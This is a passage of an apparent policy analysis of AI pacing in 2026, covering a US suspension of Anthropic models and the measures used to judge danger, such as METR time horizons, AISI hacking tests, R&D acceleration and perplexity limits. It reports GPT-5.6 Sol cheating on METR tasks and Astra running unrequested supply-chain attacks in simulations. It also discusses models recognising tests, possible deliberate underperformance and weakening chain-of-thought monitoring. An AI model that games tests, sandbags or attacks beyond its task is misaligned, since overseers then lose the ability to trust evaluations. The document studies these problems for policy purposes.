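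Many people who had no part in the dispute lost access. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the NSA was using the latest Mythos and was among those affected. British member of Parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. Nobody can show whether the suspension prevented an attack, which would be its main benefit.

Very few people could reach Bessent as Jassy did. An outside researcher with the same finding would probably have reported it to Anthropic and waited for a reply, and the security experts who disagreed with the order had to publish an open letter after it took effect. Politics also affected whom officials listened to. Axios reports that Anthropic had enlisted one cybersecurity expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". But this doesn't prove that Jassy's access decided the outcome.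 At least five other companies called officials and the NSA already wanted controls, so officials might have issued the same letter a week later without him.

The export power was poorly suited to dealing with a faulty safeguard. The letter restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital could not. Nationality matters more if the danger is a foreign intelligence service, but the letter treated allies and adversaries alike. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, so the order may also raise a constitutional question.

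Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs from being transparent with the government about their models. Anthropic had let officials test Fable before release, and the government still suspended it three days after the launch. In the short run, however, Anthropic responded to the order by promising officials more access.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

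OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities to the government. Officials had requested a limited release, which began on 26 June, and OpenAI told them which partners would get access. The law firm Mayer Brown quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release. OpenAI also said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default, according to Nextgov.

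Nolan attributed the delay to GPT-5.6's similarity to Anthropic's models and mentioned no bypass of GPT-5.6's safeguards. This fits the official's view that any model at Mythos's level should go through the government first. It also suggests that officials cared less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about the model's strength.

Officials intervened before OpenAI's general release, so its customers never lost a product they were already using. But OpenAI could learn little from Anthropic's experience. A source told Axios that OpenAI was holding its own daily technical discussions with the government and had no view into Anthropic's talks. Neither company had a published standard to work from.

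Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The delay of GPT-5.6 counts against the first explanation, since OpenAI was on better terms with the administration, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat next to Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June. But officials gave Anthropic an order and only made a request to OpenAI. That difference could reflect their dislike of Anthropic, its resistance on 12 June, or the fact that Fable was already on sale. Two cases are too few to separate these causes.

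## The measurements that leaders rely on

In June 2026, Anthropic and the Commerce Department argued over how dangerous a model was, but they had no agreed way to measure the danger. Labs, nonprofits and governments publish several measurements of AI progress, and some people want to use them to decide when to slow down. A measurement can serve that purpose only if it changes before the danger arrives and if people who disagree about pacing can agree on the result.

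### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The length is the time a skilled person would need, however long the model takes. METR has a model attempt many tasks, mostly in software engineering, where it is easy to tell whether the work succeeded. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures. A curve of this kind has the form

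P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. An imaginary model with h = 10 hours and k = 1 has an 83% chance at a two-hour task, a 50% chance at a ten-hour task and a 20% chance at a 40-hour task. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this model would be 2.5 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. But METR reads both figures off the same curve, so one can't confirm the other.

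METR is running out of tasks that are long enough to measure new models. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June, because it cheated on some of the tasks. METR got a horizon of 11 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Each choice has some merit, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The highest figure also depends on extending the curve far beyond the longest tasks. If a law had required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, the scoring rule would have determined whether Sol was well below the threshold or well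 above it, and few legislators would have thought to specify that rule.

The trend may be more useful than any single reading, but the published trends differ too. METR's January figures had the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months, while a report for American policymakers by the think tank IFP uses roughly seven months. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, compared with eightfold if it doubles every four months.

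### The AI Security Institute's hacking tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures, among other things, how far models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that AISI's results for the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend.

In September AISI reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. Such an attack reaches a target through software that the target depends on. AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber misuse filters switched off. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

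In OpenAI's own test with bait, Astra had behaved far better than Sol. The results may be compatible, because AISI counted completed attacks, and a weaker model might try as often but fail. The two tests also offered different temptations. Still, a minister who had read only one of the results would have been fairly sure which model behaved better, and reading the other would have changed their mind.

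AISI's tests have advantages as a trigger for slowing down. The lab doesn't evaluate its own model, and a completed attack in a simulation is much closer to real harm than a high benchmark score. But AISI depends on labs to supply their models, and a lab might become less willing to supply them if it expected a bad result to delay a launch. The hacking tests also don't measure dangers in other areas, such as biology.

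### The speed of research at Anthropic

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so part of the rise could come from how those models judge a similar model's contributions.

Over the same period, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. Its public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as quoted by Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. This is consistent with Claude doing 26% of the work. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do over half of the work.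 The index leaves out the help Claude gives on work that people lead, which Anthropic's staff told METR is the main way AI speeds up their research.

To measure the speed of AI progress, METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data. The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that since October 2025 this number had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged overall that progress had doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

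The result depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other choices of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

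Outsiders could not have detected the doubling themselves. IFP notes that Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, saw no recent acceleration in its independent tests up to August 2026. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. A trigger based only on released models would therefore be activated months late.

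Staff opinion is a poor substitute for measurement. In informal polls, employees who used the newest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It found that the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

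Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the speed of progress as a threshold. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the August report, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

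Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public wording in August was defensible because the central estimate was below two, but "about two" would have shown readers much more clearly how close the company was to its own threshold.

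### Perplexity

Most of these measurements describe what finished models can do. Perplexity is available earlier, because it measures how well a model has learned to predict text or computer code during pretraining. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

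perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.16. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. If the model improves and gives the last token 0.2 instead of 0.1, the perplexity falls to 2.66. Labs usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, called cross-entropy loss, which here falls from 1.15 to 0.98.

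In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own scores. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of company code kept out of training. The second and third columns below convert the scores, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI reports |
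|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities expected, but nobody knows which |

The differences look small compared with the change in abilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026 than before. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and partly to automation. METR, however, thinks AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration.

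### A shared limit on perplexity

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that labs agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Further limits would follow. He set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. OpenAI's leaders backed the idea eight days later. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their statement does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

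One advantage of the proposal is that engineers can calculate perplexity while a model is still in pretraining. A limit on perplexity also accounts for better training methods, which a limit on computing power misses. A METR employee made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The difference matters because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

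Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. The first is that labs use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Labs also split text into tokens differently. If one lab divides a passage into 60 tokens and another divides it into 75, two models that predict the whole passage equally well might score 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026) warns in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard, and they are probably right, since an auditor could divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. The auditor would also need test data that no lab had trained on.

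Reasoning leaves a more serious gap, because letting a model work through a problem step by step greatly increases its abilities without changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

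Perplexity also doesn't measure performance on any task people care about. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit of 0.70 would look precise but still be a guess about danger. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score doesn't guarantee correct answers.

The last weakness is that some of the code is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. This sets a floor on the score, and how much an improvement matters depends on where that floor is. With a hypothetical floor of 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the error that a model could still eliminate, but with a hypothetical floor of 0.30, it would remove only 17%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models get close to the floor, so equally spaced limits would not mean equal steps in ability.

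Other critics point to problems with enforcement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Labs could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, creating a stockpile that a rival might steal. And later training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

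Larsen and colleagues prefer other methods of pacing, but they still think the limit would help if a third party judged compliance, because it would gain some time and labs could amend it later. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also favours caps on computing power, and he doubts that anyone could get strong evidence that resuming was safe. His objection applies to any limit that labs are meant to lift once they can monitor their models well enough.

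### Why the readings are getting harder to trust

A test can't measure ability beyond its maximum score. METR's 16-hour ceiling and Astra's perfect score on a standard hacking test are both examples. Once models reach the top, testers can report only a minimum level of ability, and a trigger set above that level will never go off. Perplexity doesn't have this problem yet, but it will become harder to interpret as it nears its floor, which is unknown.

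Models are also recognising tests more often, and Pachocki expects this to increase. This probably makes test results look safer than they should, because a model that recognises a test has more reason to appear harmless than dangerous. Capability tests are less affected than tests of behaviour, unless the model deliberately underperforms.

One remedy is to read what models write while they work. Many models produce a chain of thought, a series of written steps towards an answer, and a monitoring program can search it for signs of cheating or remarks about being tested. But OpenAI writes that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It wants progress beyond the first shared threshold to depend mainly on how well models can be monitored. Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a suitable milestone.

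Someone would then have to measure monitorability. A tester could give models opportunities to misbehave in known ways and count how often the monitor detected the misbehavior, but the count would have the same limitation as OpenAI's replay of past failures.

Labs also control most of the evidence. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from a government that has to decide whether to act. Mowshowitz suggests Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

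Leaders often receive a statement that a lab "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. The phrase could describe strong signs that fall just short of proof, or a test too weak to settle the question. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, from 1.3 to 3, shows how little the phrase conveys, because Anthropic could truthfully say that a doubling was unproven while a critic could say that it had not been ruled out. A range and a best estimate would be more useful to a leader than either statement.

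### A threshold with measurement error

To see how such uncertainty affects a rule, suppose a law requires a pause for any model whose true danger level is above 100 points. The regulator's test has a standard error of 10 points, so about two thirds of scores fall within 10 points of the true value. The regulator tests 100 models, 90 with a true level of 90 points and 10 with a true level of 110. It has to choose a cutoff, the score at which it orders a pause.

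| Cutoff | Needless pauses, out of 90 safer models | Missed crossings, out of 10 dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| 90 points | 45 | 0.2 |
| 100 points | 14 | 1.6 |
| 110 points | 2 | 5 |

With the obvious cutoff of 100, the test classifies 84% of the models correctly. Yet most of the about 23 pauses it triggers are needless, because safer models are far more common than dangerous ones. A regulator that looked only at these pauses might conclude the test was useless and raise the cutoff to 110, which would miss half of the dangerous models.

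The best cutoff depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to pause a safer one. Lowering the cutoff from 100 to 90 avoids about 1.4 missed crossings but causes 31 more needless pauses. This is worthwhile if the first mistake is more than about 23 times as bad as the second. Many people would accept that ratio for a two-week pause and a risk of mass casualties, but fewer would accept it for a ban lasting several years. A regulator could therefore use a low cutoff for a short pause and require stronger evidence to extend it.

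Better measurement reduces both kinds of mistake. If the regulator averages four independent tests, the standard error falls to 5 points, and a cutoff of 100 produces only two needless pauses and 0.2 missed crossings. But if the dangerous models detect the tests and score 10 points too low on all of them, they average about 100, and the regulator misses half of them however often it repeats the tests. It would then need other kinds of evidence, such as records of what the models do in ordinary use.

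## What leaders, staff and experts say they assume

Leaders have to judge how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one, because no test can determine that. Their judgment depends on what they assume about how soon AI will build its own successors, how close their rivals are, whether those rivals would also slow down, what safety researchers could do with the time, and what would be lost by waiting. Most public arguments about pacing are about one of these assumptions.

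### How Amodei's position changed

Until early 2026, Amodei and Anthropic mostly backed transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on AI's effects on jobs. He thought stricter safety rules would probably miss the worst risks while nobody knew what form those risks would take. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that the dangers had become clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. He wanted governments to be able to block or reverse a model's release if outside tests found unacceptable risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. He thought tougher measures might become necessary fairly soon, but did not yet propose any.

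Three months later, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. One was that progress, he wrote, had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

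That forecast is unusually easy to check because it covers March to September 2027. It assumes that agents will become much more capable while behaving about as badly as they do now. The capability gains are likely on current trends. It is less certain that behavior will stay as bad, because labs have changed their training and monitoring since July, though nobody yet knows how well the changes work.

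Amodei also assumes that safety researchers can use the time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use it for: more careful operations, alignment, longer testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In his November essay, Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe this, because Anthropic's strategy only makes sense if competent work and moderate caution are enough. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. If they don't do the same for much stronger systems, an extra year or two may be far too little.

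### The law Amodei proposes

The November essay sets out five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. A government agency, or private testers it licenses, would test the models. Every frontier lab would have to accept embedded evaluators. The other two principles deal with speed.

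Amodei suggests that labs wait 60 to 90 days at first before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, although it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

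The comparison is a good one because this wait, like Anthropic's own, would set a lab back further as self-improvement got stronger. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one did. During a 90-day wait they keep using the old model and do work that would have taken 75 days with the new one, so the lab loses 15 days. If the new model made research five times as fast, the lab would lose 72 days. Accepting the rule therefore sets a careful lab back little today, but a lab close to full automation would have the strongest reason to evade it.

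The last principle lets an agency set capability thresholds and the safety and security a model must have at each one. The agency could block the training or use of any model that fell short. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power and names CAISI as a possible agency, according to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the plan in some detail. The agency would not have to show that the danger was imminent, whereas Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge that it was. Anthropic ought to explain which standard of proof it wants, since it publicly supports the lower one while circulating a bill with the higher one.

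Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. Both positions would give Anthropic more legal duties than a single national rule replacing state laws would.

### OpenAI's limit relative to people

In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own case for limits, based on a different worry. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore propose limiting how far superintelligence exceeds people, with a limit that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Labs would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

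Amodei argues mainly that safety work needs time to catch up. OpenAI's argument implies that a lab might have to wait even after finishing its alignment work, because people would not understand what they were supervising. This principle is more demanding but also vaguer, since nobody has a scale that compares a model's intelligence with a person's. OpenAI offers perplexity as the closest approximation, though that measure has problems.

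In a post, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should make the same commitment. They also wrote that developers must keep competing commercially and nationally. They reconcile these aims through shared standards, which depend on rivals agreeing. The post doesn't explain what OpenAI would do if rivals refused.

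### What lab employees asked for

In July 2026, before either chief executive called for limits, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement that has 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories include Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

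The statement concerns automated AI development, not AI in general. It doesn't ask anyone to pause, or even to slow down yet. It sets no date, threshold or budget, and commits no employer to anything. Daniel Eth, an AI safety commentator quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can switch off.

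The request was modest, which probably helped to attract senior people who disagree about much else. In comments attached to the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow a "deadly race". Shengjia Zhao of Meta warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed to help establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the concern and knows that the others know. This matters in a race because a lab's private wish to slow down doesn't help it until its rivals know about it.

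People inside the labs see models before the public does, so their worry reflects information that outsiders lack. But the signatories were self-selected, and the number of names doesn't show what share of all employees agrees. They also risked little by signing, because they were asking the government to act, not their own managers.

Some staff have gone further and questioned whether companies can release their newest models safely. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote in July that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with new models arriving every couple of weeks. By the start of December, according to a headline on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, AI developers were asking companies to stop publishing their latest models because the models were becoming too dangerous. The headline gave no names or numbers, so it is poor evidence of how common the view was.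 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared the doubt and was holding back new models until the company could block misuse more reliably.

### How close AI is to building its successor

The case for acting now is much stronger if full recursive self-improvement is near, and Amodei thinks it may be. According to Freedom Bunker, he calls such self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company.

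Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code is only one input to research, so METR's estimate of a doubled pace is a better guide to the overall effect. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes an experiment closer to research, in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The experiment covered only one problem and very few people, and the article acknowledges that such results don't show when research will be fully automated.

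There are also reasons to expect AI self-improvement to slow down. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training material in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It can write many problems, keep the ones whose solutions pass the check, and train on those. This is much harder where nobody can check an answer quickly. Self-improvement might therefore be fast in programming and slower elsewhere. That would weaken the case for urgency about superintelligence more than the case for urgency about cyberattacks, which depend heavily on programming.

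### Those who reject a slowdown

Amodei's September essay won quick support from some rivals. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to accept independent evaluators, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

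The Trump administration rejected the idea of pacing AI development and called it a hoax, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Axios reported in September that Trump thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. His administration had nevertheless taken two of Anthropic's models offline in June, so it was willing to hold back particular models. It objected to a general slowdown, and perhaps to rules that would limit its own discretion.

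Jensen Huang also disagreed. He is the chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if labs trained less. Zuckerberg's position depends on each company noticing the danger in time and accepting the disadvantage of delaying alone, which the July signatories doubt will happen.

Other critics think the leading labs want rules that protect them from competition. One critic quoted by HotAir says Anthropic's sample legislation would catch smaller firms because it would define frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's largest models use. But Anthropic's published proposal would cover only developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If the sample bill kept those financial thresholds,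 a small start-up would be exempt however much computing it used.

HotAir also argues that Anthropic and its allies built or funded the only organisations able to do the auditing, so the company would in effect have its friends inspect its rivals. The field is small and the worry about independence is reasonable, but it is a better reason to train government inspectors, which Amodei's plan would allow, than to have no inspectors.

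Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. His objection is harder to dismiss after the June order, when one department acted on evidence it never published. Amodei does want a defined procedure for blocking a model, though, and his June essay called for protection against political favouritism. How well these safeguards would work depends on details he hasn't given, such as who hears an appeal and how quickly.

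### China and the size of the American lead

Amodei says US labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he would like an extra year or two for alignment. An American slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed or fell further behind for other reasons. He therefore combines pacing with tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.

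The lead may be smaller than he thinks. HotAir reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's Astra on one index. There could still be large gaps in abilities the index doesn't measure, and a published Chinese model is little evidence of what American labs have in reserve. But Chinese models can cost as little as a thirtieth as much as American ones, and American companies already rely on them, so customers could switch if US labs fell behind.

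China's public response was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions aimed at China. The export controls in Amodei's plan make it safer for the US to slow down alone, but they also give Beijing reason to see the slowdown as a way of keeping China behind, and so to refuse to join it.

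Chinese institutions take self-improvement seriously. China's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards it, which suggests that the two governments have something to negotiate about. But two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a five-stage road map for achieving self-improvement. This suggests that Chinese labs won't wait for the outcome of any negotiations.

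| Who | Self-improvement | Rivals and China | Gain and cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Full version possible in the near future | US labs should slow under law; export controls hold China back | A year or two could greatly cut the risk; delay costs part of a small lead |
| Altman and Brockman, for OpenAI | No date given | Labs need shared standards | Time to make models easier to monitor; acting alone is costly |
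| July signatories | Labs could be close to automating research | Nobody will slow down alone | Time for security and oversight, once the tools exist |
| Trump administration | No date given | No public offer to slow down | A slowdown would hold back American AI |
| Zuckerberg | No date given | Companies can act separately | Delay can fix a particular model; a general slowdown is unnecessary |
| HotAir | Treats the warnings as self-serving | China will not slow down | Rules would mainly protect large US labs |
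| Chinese government | Warns of a self-accelerating trend | Rejects the plan as confrontational | No public estimate |

These exchanges give little attention to the people a delay would harm, though Amodei does raise the issue. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, a great many people would die because of a year's delay. He answers that progress would still seem fast. A better reply is that faster drug approval could make up for a modest delay in AI development. His June essay says new drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through regulators in the US and Europe, although he doesn't use this to answer the objection.

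### Why public support reveals little about private reasons

Chief executives' public statements about pacing may not show what they believe, because they are speaking to investors, recruits, regulators and rivals. An executive who privately opposed any slowdown might still praise pacing, because doing so sounds responsible and doesn't commit the company to anything. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when Amodei published his September essay, and xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. Opponents of slowing down have interests too, so their arguments are no better evidence of what they believe.

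A chief executive's public support for pacing can be weak evidence of what he would do, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all chief executives would really slow down if their rivals did. Of these, 90% say publicly that they support pacing, but so do 70% of the others. Hearing a chief executive support pacing should then raise an observer's estimate that he means it from 50% to only 56%. An action that requires a sacrifice is stronger evidence. If 60% of the sincere executives would delay a training run, but only 20% of the others would, a delay should raise the estimate from 50% to 75%. The observer still wouldn't know why the executive chose that moment or that length of delay.

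### What surveys have found

Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to give acceptable answers. The largest such survey of AI researchers was run in October 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey.

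AI Impacts also asked what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% the current speed, and 38% somewhat or much faster. The question told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so researchers were divided even when they had no reason to fear being overtaken. They answered before the events of 2026, when the "current speed" was much slower than it is now.

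The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, was 2047. These dates are far later than Amodei's, but the panel used a demanding definition of AGI as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate AI research well before it met that standard. The institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

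Surveys of officials are rarer and cover people further from these decisions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) compares 2022 and 2023 surveys of local American policymakers, who have no power over training runs. Many did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. A majority supported government oversight, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys.

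No published survey covers the people who decide: the chief executives and safety officers of frontier labs, and the ministers and senior officials who can restrict a model. There may be only a few dozen of them, so it would be hard to report their answers in detail without revealing who gave them.

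## Experiments and simulation exercises with officials

No published experiment appears to have tested how the leaders who make pacing decisions respond to evidence. Researchers have run experiments with other officials, including mayors, councillors, aid staff and civil servants, about matters such as tax letters and school meals. Simulation exercises, in which people act out an AI crisis, are much closer to the subject but have no control groups.

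### What Brazilian mayors did with research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian mayors. These mayors are directly elected and have wide personal power over local policy, which makes them better stand-ins for ministers or chief executives than most officials are.

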